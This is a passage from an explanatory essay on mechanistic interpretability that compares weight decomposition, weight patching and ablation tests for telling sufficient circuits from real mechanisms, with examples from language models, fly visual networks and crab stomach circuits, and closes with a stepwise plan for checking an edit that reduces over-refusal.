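*W′* = *m₁U₁V₁*ᵀ + *m₂U₂V₂*ᵀ + … + *m*_Δ Δ,

where Δ is whatever part of *W* the subcomponents leave out. Each multiplier *m_c* takes a random value between *g_c* and 1, so an unimportant subcomponent may be present, absent or anywhere in between. Δ always has an importance of 0. Training penalises both changes to the output and high importance values.

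Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made two main changes in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Besides random multipliers, they used adversarial ones, which an optimiser sets so that they disturb the output as much as possible. They also penalised subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which favours splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.

They explain why partial removals are needed with a deliberately useless decomposition. It gives each training input its own component, which produces the right output, and marks all the other components as unimportant for that input. Removing all the others at once reproduces the network's outputs perfectly, although the components are just a lookup table and contain nothing about how the network works. But if some of the others stay in place, they interfere and the output is wrong.

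The stricter test can also reject a sufficient circuit made of real weights. Suppose the three-weight model has weights (1, −1, 1) and threshold 1. The weights sum to 1, so the output is on. Keeping only w₁ also gives a sum of 1, so {w₁} is a sufficient circuit. But {w₁} fails the stricter test, because an adversary can restore w₂ without w₃, which lowers the sum to 0 and turns the output off. The set {w₁, w₃} passes, because its sum is 2 without w₂ and 1 with it.

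### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The method used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents they provided, and an average of 205 were important at each token. When they varied the number provided by a factor of eight, the number used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that the method did not simply produce narrower components whenever more were available.

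The model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". The team searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways, first by removing all the others together and then by also testing random and adversarial combinations.

| Search | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her", all others removed | Probability of "her", adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
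| All others removed together | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six form two easily understood pathways. One carries gender information from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other responds to the verb and favours a pronoun. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so they pass a test on a new prompt as well as the sufficiency test. But they give "her" a higher probability than the model does, because they leave out pathways that favour other words. When an adversary restores some of those pathways, the prediction disappears. The six are therefore a sufficient circuit but only a small part of the computation.

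The search does not establish that 150 is the true number, because its adversary took only four optimisation steps, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. For the decomposition as a whole, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 adversarial steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but not completely robust, because an adversary can combine tiny effects from inactive parts in ways that would never matter in practice. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

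Their second example shows that a test of necessity can also mislead inside a small circuit. The model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v", and assigns ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the subcomponents that write the output of layer 1's attention lowered this to 0.015 in the full model, but left the probability at about 1 in the circuit with everything else removed. Someone who ran only the second test would conclude that layer 1's attention does not matter.

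The decomposition also raises doubts about using attention heads as the unit of analysis. One query subcomponent in layer 1 makes tokens attend to those just before them. Removing it sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it strongly. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would have split a single mechanism into several.

### Why redundancy defeats the objective

Adversarial removal exposes components that work against the answer, but not redundant ones. In the original three-weight model, with weights (1, 1, 0) and threshold 1, suppose the method marks only w₁ as important. The adversary can then set w₂ to anything between 0 and 1, but the sum never falls below 1, so the output stays on. Marking w₂ as important too would raise the penalty without improving the output. Training therefore favours {w₁} or {w₂} over the pair, even though both weights contribute to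 the sum.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that transformers can have the same problem wherever a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, is saturated. Suppose two mechanisms each raise the right token's logit by 10 relative to its only rival. The right token's probability is 0.99995 with one mechanism and almost exactly 1 with both, so losing one barely changes the output. If each mechanism added only 1, the probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.88, and losing one would noticeably change the loss.

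This matters especially for their own method, which decomposes only the parts of a model that process chosen target inputs. Training alternates between the target inputs and ordinary text. On target inputs, the subcomponents must reproduce the output even when an adversary removes Δ, while on ordinary text Δ stays in place. Anything the target inputs do not seem to need, including redundant mechanisms, ends up in Δ, where nobody examines it.

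The ordinary text is still necessary. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a five-input toy model using only input 2, the part of the first matrix that handles input 2 was correct, but the parts for the other inputs were arbitrary because nothing constrained them. With both kinds of data, they recovered one subcomponent per matrix, and those in the first and last matrices resembled the ones from a full decomposition.

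### Checking for a hidden equivalent

Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a check for redundant mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. They remove a subcomponent *X* from the bare circuit, which contains only the active subcomponents, and then from the full model. If Δ or the inactive subcomponents contain an equivalent of *X*, it can compensate only in the full model, so removing *X* should do less damage there.

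Let *B* be either the full model or the bare circuit. The damage is the average of

KL(original ‖ *B* without *X*) − KL(original ‖ *B*)

over the inputs on which *X* is active. They flag *X* if the damage is below 0.1 in the full model and above 0.2 in the bare circuit. In the three-weight model at threshold 1, the check would flag w₁ in the bare circuit {w₁}.

Both cut-offs are necessary. One excludes cases where removing *X* seriously disrupts the full model, because the two divergences are then no longer comparable. In one of the real cases, many removals damaged the full model more than the circuit. The other excludes cases where removing *X* does little damage to the circuit, because an equivalent then has no effect to reduce. Only a small fraction of subcomponents meet both conditions.

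The check is a limited form of the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2. Because it removes only one part at a time, it can miss redundancy among three mechanisms. If two are in the circuit and the third is in Δ, removing either of the two damages neither the circuit nor the model. A flag also doesn't show that the hidden equivalent was active before the removal, because self-repair would produce the same result.

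Vigouroux and Sharkey built a model with redundant layers to test whether the check can detect redundancy. The input is a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and the model must copy the number. Each of its two attention layers was switched off 40% of the time during training, but never both at once, so each learned to do the whole task alone. No other component can replace the final projection that follows them.

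The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, and the check flagged many of those it had kept. The results on real models were more mixed:

- In a 12-layer transformer that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the decomposition appeared to capture all the relevant computation.
- In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had studied, a decomposition of everything used on CSS (the code that sets the style of web pages) showed preliminary signs of missing redundant mechanisms.

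The CSS result is harder to interpret because the bare circuit already differed from the model by a KL divergence of about 0.6. The formula subtracts this difference, but an imperfect circuit may be more sensitive to further losses for reasons unrelated to redundancy.

A separate experiment supports the result for the 12-layer model. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the subcomponents specific to "np" or "pd" from the full model but left Δ in place, and the model could no longer complete the phrase. If the model had a hidden equivalent of those subcomponents that could take over, it should still have completed the phrase.

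### Whether the components come out the same each time

If decomposition finds a network's real mechanisms, repeating it from a different random start should give similar components. Two full decompositions of the four-layer model had an average best-match cosine similarity of only 0.48 for the written directions and 0.51 for the read directions. Targeted decompositions of the two import prompts agreed strongly, especially in the subcomponents' read directions.

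Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents they had found for both prompts together, 69 closely matched at least one from the separate runs.

Decompositions from different runs can disagree without being wrong. A mechanism that needs a rank-two matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in many ways, and only the sum is meaningful. Narrow target data can also merge mechanisms that always act together. This probably helps explain why the same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition but only 77 in the targeted one, so the 77 are not a count of the mechanisms involved.

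### Editing one component without disturbing others

If a component does one job, changing it should affect that job and little else. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this by swapping the directions written by two pairs of subcomponents, without changing what the subcomponents read. The 12-layer model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than deletion, because training had not optimised for such swaps and Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs. But the phrases are short, memorised sequences, and the researchers expect that editing world knowledge would be harder.

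Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but fine-tuning the same matrix on 947 examples gave a better balance between success and side effects. They had chosen this task because the model seemed to have subcomponents devoted to it.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) made a larger comparison on one attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They compared their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), with the adversarial method of Bushnaq and colleagues and with a transcoder, an existing method that they reinterpreted as a decomposition of weights. ASPD ties each weight component to a feature of the model's activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output directly. It leaves out the losses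 that make the components add up to the original weights and keep the components removable in any combination.

To measure selective editing, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder, which describes the matrix's output as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then picked a feature, deleted the 1 to 50 components with the largest estimated effect on it, and calculated

targeting = change in the chosen feature / total change in all features.

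Finally, they divided this score by the score for deleting the same number of random components from the same decomposition.

| Method | Targeting | Ratio to random deletions |
|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.053 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.050 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.020 | 0.9 |

ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as targeted as random ones, while the adversarial method's edits were slightly less targeted than random ones. But only about 5% of the total change under ASPD was in the chosen feature. The ratio also depends on how targeted each method's random deletions are. The transcoder's edits were almost as well targeted as ASPD's, but its ratio was less than half as large, so most of that gap must come from the random deletions.

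The adversarial method did poorly partly because it is difficult to train on a large model. To test whether the method's components responded to coherent sets of texts, a language model tried to pick out the odd text. It succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 57% for ASPD's components. In GPT-2 small, the adversarial method's components were easier to interpret, at 37%, but its edits still had a ratio of only 0.9.

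The measure also favours ASPD, because it gives higher scores to components that change a single activation feature, and ASPD builds its components around such features. A real mechanism that changes several features at once would score poorly.

Even a well-targeted edit would be weak evidence that the deleted component was a mechanism. Cao and colleagues delete a component by subtracting its *uv*ᵀ from the matrix, but one can subtract any *uv*ᵀ from any matrix, whether or not the network's computation used it. Like setting w₃ to −2, the subtraction can add a new effect. ASPD's training reduces this risk by requiring the components together to reproduce the matrix's output on real text, though it does not require them to add up to the matrix. Cao and colleagues found that adding the omitted losses to the transcoder made most of its scores worse. They still think being able to remove components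 in any combination could be valuable, but are unsure whether it is achievable.

ASPD recovered known structure in GPT-2 small without being given a description of it. In one of the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues identified, deleting a pair of query and key components largely suppressed the head's attention to the repeated name.

### Moving weights between two models

A component can matter to a behaviour because training wrote the behaviour into its weights, or because it passes on a signal that another component produces. Activation patching does not separate these cases. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by *a*, a head multiplies the result by *b*, and training changes *a* from 0 to 1 while *b* stays at 1. For an input of 1, interventions on the original model give these results:

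| Change to the original model | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Copy the head's activation from the trained model | 1 |
| Copy the head's weight from the trained model | 0 |
| Copy the neuron's weight from the trained model | 1 |

The head's activation restores the behaviour because it already contains the neuron's contribution. Copying the weights shows that only the neuron had changed.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, applied this idea to Llama models before and after instruction tuning. Like skill grafting, their method copies trained weights into the original model, but only one head or neuron at a time. They compared the results with activation patching. They studied six kinds of instruction, mainly to write in English capitals.

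Judging long written answers after every patch would be slow and unreliable, so they used an internal measure. They averaged the difference in the tuned model's residual stream between prompts with and without the instruction, which gave a direction *v*. Let *F* be the similarity between a model's residual stream and *v*. The score of component *c* is the average over prompts of

(*F* after copying *c* − *F* of the original) / (*F* of the tuned model − *F* of the original).

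A score of 1 means that copying one component closes the whole gap. Exact patching of neurons took about 25 hours on a 3-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate took six seconds and agreed with exact patching on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons. On a 13-billion-parameter model the agreement was only 49%, so the estimate is better for screening than for a final ranking.

Activation patching mainly selected attention heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching mainly selected neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more, and removing them also damaged performance. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are candidate sources of the instruction signal, which the heads gather and pass to later neurons that carry out the instruction.

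To check this account, they traced which neurons supplied the 20 highest-ranked heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, these neurons overlapped with those from Weight Patching by 35% on average across the heads and tasks, and by up to 78% for a single head on the capitals task. This overlap supports the proposed order of events, although both methods rely on the weight changes from the same training.

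The contrast between heads and neurons may be partly due to how the method copies them. It copies all of a neuron's associated weights, but only the query and output weights of a head, because several heads can share key and value weights. If training changed the key or value weights in ways that contribute to the behaviour, the method would understate the heads' role as a source of it.

Sun and colleagues describe Weight Patching as a test of sufficiency. If researchers copy one component at a time, it can, like denoising, miss changes that only work together. This may matter for the early neurons, since removing a group of them could make performance collapse even though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

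The method also identifies a source only by comparison with the original model, so a component whose weights did not change during tuning always scores 0, even if the tuned model cannot follow the instruction without it.

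## Which tests told a sufficient set from a mechanism in these cases

A set of neurons can pass one control and fail another, as the neurons for capital-city questions did. The table compares nine tests and gives an example of each one changing the conclusion.

| Test | Can rule out | Cannot rule out | Where it made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits trained at random locations | An edit that works only because almost any location would do | A location that is easy to steer from but idle in the unedited model | Alpaca's truthfulness: random heads often matched the selected ones |
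| Random sets of equal size | An effect that any set of that size would have | A general signal that the model needs for every input | Qwen's loops: random positions failed at 1,398 weights but worked at 139,750 |
| Search for disjoint alternatives | The claim that only one set is sufficient | Further alternatives outside the search | Two-step questions: disjoint neuron subsets flipped 17 of 28 answers |
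| Ablation with backups also removed | A part that looks dispensable only because others take over | A backup that is idle until other parts fail | GPT-2's naming circuit: removing the name movers alone cost only 5% |
| Content-matched replacement | A signal that is the same for all comparable inputs | General disruption by unfamiliar values | Capital-city neurons: zeroing had an effect, but values from other questions had none |
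| Comparison of internal directions | Two edits that suppress the same signal in the same layers | Different early changes that lead to the same later computation | Qwen's loops: only Astra's edit reduced the loop direction |
| New inputs and budgets | Two edits that seem equivalent only under one set of conditions | Differences under conditions nobody tried | Qwen's loops: the better edit depended on the token limit |
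| Interchange interventions | An algorithm whose steps the network does not follow | Rival algorithms that make the same predictions | Logic networks: 4 of 56 algorithms passed |
| Proofs from weights | An explanation too vague to guarantee the network's answers | Another explanation that guarantees them equally well | Permutation networks: the coset account gave a bound of 0% |

Training the weights at random positions, as Syed did, is a stronger control than copying in fine-tuned values, as in the grafting experiments, because training gives the random set a fairer chance of working.

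Only interchange interventions and proofs test a proposed algorithm, so a set of weights could pass all the other tests without anyone knowing what it computes. Interchange interventions require someone to propose an algorithm first, and the proofs so far cover only small networks.

### Sufficient connections with no path to the output

Many of these tests replace a component's activation, and the replacement value can supply the answer. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) found this problem in flyvis, a neural network modelled on the fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between real neurons, and its remaining 734 parameters were learned by training it to estimate motion in films. Dhawan tested its 604 connections, each linking one cell type to another.

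Each search looked for a small set of connections that could reproduce the network's response to moving patterns when all the others were ablated. A set passed if it got the direction and strength of the response about right on at least six of eight clips. When the ablated connections carried no current, no search in any of the ten trained models found a passing set of 60 or fewer connections. When they carried their average current for the same clip, 16 of 20 searches found a passing set, with a median size of 4.5 connections. Only three of those sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the network's output.

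The averages had leaked information about the stimulus. Suppose a connection carries an average current of +1 when a pattern moves left and −1 when it moves right. If a researcher replaces its current with the average for the same clip, the supposedly ablated connection still signals the direction to later cells. Averaging over both clips gives 0, which removes that information. For the main experiments on single connections, Dhawan therefore took averages from other films, in which the patterns moved in different directions.

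The leak distorted the results much less when Dhawan ablated one connection at a time. For the response to an ordinary moving pattern, about 16 of the 20 most important connections were the same with the leaky and corrected averages. A sufficiency test is probably more vulnerable because it replaces nearly all the connections at once, and each can leak a little. In GPT-2's naming circuit, Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging over sentences with unrelated names.

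A loose measure of success caused a separate error. Dhawan accepted any response above 80% of the normal one, and sets of two to eight connections passed. But removing most of the network could inflate the response, sometimes to more than a thousand times its normal size. The same sets reproduced the normal response to at most two of the eight clips.

Beating random sets would not have shown that a set was sufficient either. In all 50 published versions of flyvis, Dhawan kept only the cell types in the known motion pathways and checked whether the motion-detecting cells still preferred the same directions. These cell types beat all 20 random sets of equal size in 35 versions, but met the criterion for sufficiency in only four. Nearly every random set scored zero, so a set with a low score could still beat them all.

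Dhawan also searched each version for a sufficient set of cell types, adding one type at a time. The search found a set in 25 of the 50 versions, although all 50 had learned the same task. A circuit found in one trained network may therefore not be sufficient in another.

### Circuits that behave alike until conditions change

Biologists have long known that different circuits can produce the same behaviour. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated about 20 million versions of the pyloric circuit, which produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and other crustaceans. They varied seven synaptic strengths and the properties of three classes of neuron, then scored each version on fifteen criteria from biological recordings. Roughly 400,000 versions (about 2%) met all fifteen, and synaptic strengths among them differed by a factor of up to about 100.

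Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, ask whether the successful circuits in this result are redundant or degenerate. Redundant elements are interchangeable in every context, while degenerate ones are different but produce the same output under some conditions, so they may respond differently when conditions change. Prinz and colleagues simulated each circuit under only one condition, so their screen shows that many solutions exist but not whether they are equivalent. One synapse was consistently weak in the successful circuits, which suggests to Paclet and Duprat that the contributions are not all interchangeable.

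They contrast the screen with a 2021 experiment by Powell and colleagues on the gastric mill, another circuit in the crab's stomach. Stimulating a particular neuron or applying a peptide produces similar rhythms in this circuit, but through different neurons. A hormone affected the two rhythms differently, even though it acted on the same current in the same neuron. Input from a sensory nerve affected both rhythms similarly, so testing only that input would have given no evidence that the mechanisms differed.

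Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy is relative to a system, an output and a perturbation. In the comparison of edits to Qwen, these are the model, its mathematics scores and a change in the token limit. Astra's edit and Syed's both improve the scores, but they respond differently when the token limit changes. Even if they had responded alike, they could still have worked by different mechanisms.

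Which circuits count as sufficient also depends on the output the researcher measures. In a model of the spinal cord and arm that Paclet and Duprat discuss, the arm still moved smoothly without feedback from the tendons, but a characteristic three-part pattern of muscle activity disappeared. The minimal circuit is therefore smaller if the researcher measures only the movement. Similarly, GPT-2's alternative naming circuits overlapped more when they had to match all of the model's probabilities.

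### How much error to allow

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, show that whether a circuit looks unique can also depend on the permitted loss. They examined a published 148-neuron circuit from a simulation of fly walking. It passed all 32 tests with new parameter values, and removing any one of its three interneurons made it fail. They found no other sufficient circuit that small with a permitted loss of 0.05, but at 0.10 other circuits of 148 or 149 neurons also passed.

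Their searches always keep the stimulated neurons and the measured motor neurons, so they also test those neurons alone. In a model of the fly's nerve cord, those neurons were already enough, with a loss of 0.051, so a search there could return almost any additional neurons and still appear to have found a sufficient circuit. In a model of the whole central nervous system, the same kind of baseline failed every time, with a loss of 0.746. Adding 93 neurons lowered the loss to 0.462, which is still a large error. The equivalent baseline for GPT-2's naming circuit would keep the MLPs and knock out every attention head.

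Mahdavi and colleagues also have a measure that helps to find backups. If *D*(*K*) is the damage from removing the parts in *K*, and *A* contains the parts already removed, the interaction between parts *i* and *j* is

γ = *D*(*A* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) + *D*(*A*) − *D*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *D*(*A* ∪ {*j*}).

In the three-weight model with nothing yet removed, let the damage be 1 if the output turns off and 0 if it stays on. At threshold 1, removing either active weight alone does no damage but removing both does, so γ = 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1. At threshold 2, removing either one alone turns the output off, as does removing both, so γ = 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive γ therefore indicates parts that can replace each other, and a negative γ indicates parts whose separate damage overlaps, as when both belong to one route.

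In the walking circuit, one pair had a value of −0.89, but 24 randomly drawn pairs all had a value of exactly zero. Testing a few random pairs can therefore miss the interactions that matter.

### Repairing a fault, installing a skill and explaining a behaviour

A researcher who wants to repair a fault needs to know whether the edit works on new inputs, what else it changes, and whether a simpler remedy would work as well. The location of the edit matters less. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026), separate runs of an AI agent produced edits of 142 and 10,122 parameters to the same physics model. The smaller edit left an unwanted response of 0.06, and the larger one left 0.05. For repair, the smaller edit is therefore preferable if its side effects are no worse, but this result isn't evidence that the 142 parameters caused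 the fault.

A claim that an edit installed a skill requires a comparison with what the unedited model can already do. *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (2026) examines whether an edit only lets the model complete work it could already do, or changes how it works out the answer. One way to tell is to compare only finished answers. On that comparison, Yang and colleagues found that Astra's edit to Qwen was no more accurate than cutting off the model's thinking, stopping its loops or raising the temperature. The edit's lead over these remedies came from the edited model finishing more answers.

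A test that finds no new skill is informative only if it could have detected one. To measure their test's sensitivity, Yang and colleagues added to the edited model's answers some correct ones that were beyond the unedited model's reach. The test detected the addition in 80% of trials once it reached 8% on MATH-500, 2% on GSM8K and 4% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, so it could have missed a smaller new skill.

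To explain an existing behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the unedited model. Tests that do this include ablating backup components, replacing activations with matched values and swapping the variables of a proposed algorithm. A successful edit can suggest where to look, but it may work through a pathway that the edit itself created.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that how precisely a model's internal variables must be known depends on the task. A classifier can use any linear mixture that keeps two groups separable. Steering requires knowing the group of dimensions that carries a concept, and editing knowledge requires knowing the individual elements. The requirement for editing seems too strict if the aim is only to change an answer, since ROME succeeded in nearly every layer. It is more plausible if the aim is to change one fact without disturbing others.

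### When sufficiency is enough

A developer whose aim is control has a strong reason not to look for the mechanism at all. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Nanda and others to judge interpretability methods pragmatically, by their results on tasks chosen to represent the real goal. A developer who wants Alpaca to be truthful can edit any head that works. Having several options helps, because the developer can combine them or choose the one that needs the fewest resources. Adding Syed's edit to Astra's gave the best mathematics score, although nobody has fully established how either edit works.

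Knowing which weights hold a fact may not help much either. In the unlearning experiments by Lee and colleagues, training the weights that held the planted facts worked no better than training a different random set. Tests on new questions also directly measure what the developer cares about, whereas an explanation of the mechanism is indirect evidence that the edit will keep working.

The main reply is that control found on one set of inputs may not extend to others. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a chosen task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. Syed's largest edit, for example, raised accuracy on GSM8K, which was not in its training data, from 13.6% to 56.1%. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the edited model finished its thinking on 36 of 164 problems, compared with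 61 for the unedited model. Its accuracy fell from 27.4% to 23.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues report larger gaps between an edit's gains on the problems used to develop it and its gains on new ones. In the smaller of the two Qwen models, a candidate edit for medical questions gained 17.19 points on development problems but only 0.24 on the final test, where the unedited model had scored 10.57% and had plenty of room to improve. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, a candidate edit for mathematics gained 29.69 points in development but lost 0.35 on the final test. This is weaker evidence, because the unedited model had already scored 97.70% on that test. Some of the gap probably comes from choosing the best of many small evaluations, since the highest score is often partly luck. Astra rejected both candidates and kept the original weights.

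Other edits raise the same concern. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, 2026) greatly reduced loops in Gemma 4 E2B by reversing the sign of one neuron. They measured the reduction on the same prompts and random seeds they had used to choose the edit, and they do not claim to have found a universal loop circuit. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model edited itself to stop running out of tokens, then withdrew the edit when broader tests indicated that it did not help with new problems.

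These examples support broader testing, but they do not show that control requires knowledge of the mechanism. Testing on new inputs exposed the failures, and a defender of the pragmatic approach would recommend it too. The case for knowing the mechanism is stronger when developers cannot sample the inputs that matter, such as attacks that nobody has invented yet. Such knowledge helped in the *LACUNA* experiments, where unlearning resisted attacks much better when it changed the weights that held the planted details. However, an explanation tested only on familiar inputs may also fail on unfamiliar ones.

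### Testing a new edit in order

Suppose an AI agent finds a rank-one edit to one MLP layer that stops a model from refusing harmless questions about medicines. The agent explains that the layer contained a faulty danger signal. As *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns, a search can find a successful edit without any understanding of the network, so the researcher should treat this explanation as a hypothesis. The cheapest tests come first:

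1. Try the edit on new questions, different wordings and longer conversations, and check that the model still refuses dangerous requests. If the effect disappears, the researcher can claim control only on the original prompts. If it persists without serious side effects, the claim extends to the conditions tested.

2. Give the unedited model the same questions with different instructions, and sample several answers. If it sometimes answers correctly, the edit at least partly releases an ability that the model already had. If it never does, the edit may have added something, although other instructions might still produce the answers.

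3. Train edits of the same form and size at 20 random locations. If many work, the original edit's success provides little evidence that its location is special. If none works, the location is unusually suitable for control, but the unedited model may still not use it to refuse. Twenty failures are also compatible with up to about 14% of locations working, at 95% confidence, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

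4. Return to the unedited model and replace what the layer writes along the edit's direction with an average from unrelated text. Measure the probability of refusal, not just whether the model refuses. If it falls, the layer contributes to refusal. If it does not, ablate possible backups separately and then together with the layer. A fall only after the joint ablation means that the layer can support refusal, and the researcher must measure its direct effect in a normal run to see whether it is active or a backup. If nothing changes, the edit probably adds a new contribution, like setting w₃ to −2 in the three-weight model.

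5. If the layer contributes, replace the same part of its output with values from another harmless question that the model refuses, then with values from one that it answers. If neither replacement affects refusal, the layer probably carries a signal common to all these questions. If only values from the answered question reduce refusal, the layer carries information that distinguishes the two groups.

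6. State what the layer computes and how later layers use it. One account might be that the layer detects the name of a drug and a later layer triggers a refusal if the question also mentions a dose. Swap these variables between questions and compare the results with the predictions of this account and at least one rival. If the predictions fail, the researcher should reject the account but can keep the conclusions from steps 4 and 5. If they hold on new questions and the rival's fail, the researcher can claim a mechanism at that level of description, for the inputs tested.

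A developer who only wants to fix the refusals could stop after step 1, or after step 2 if changing the instructions works as well as the edit. Someone who wants to explain the refusals should continue past step 3 even if edits at many random locations work, because the original layer may still contribute to refusal in the unedited model.
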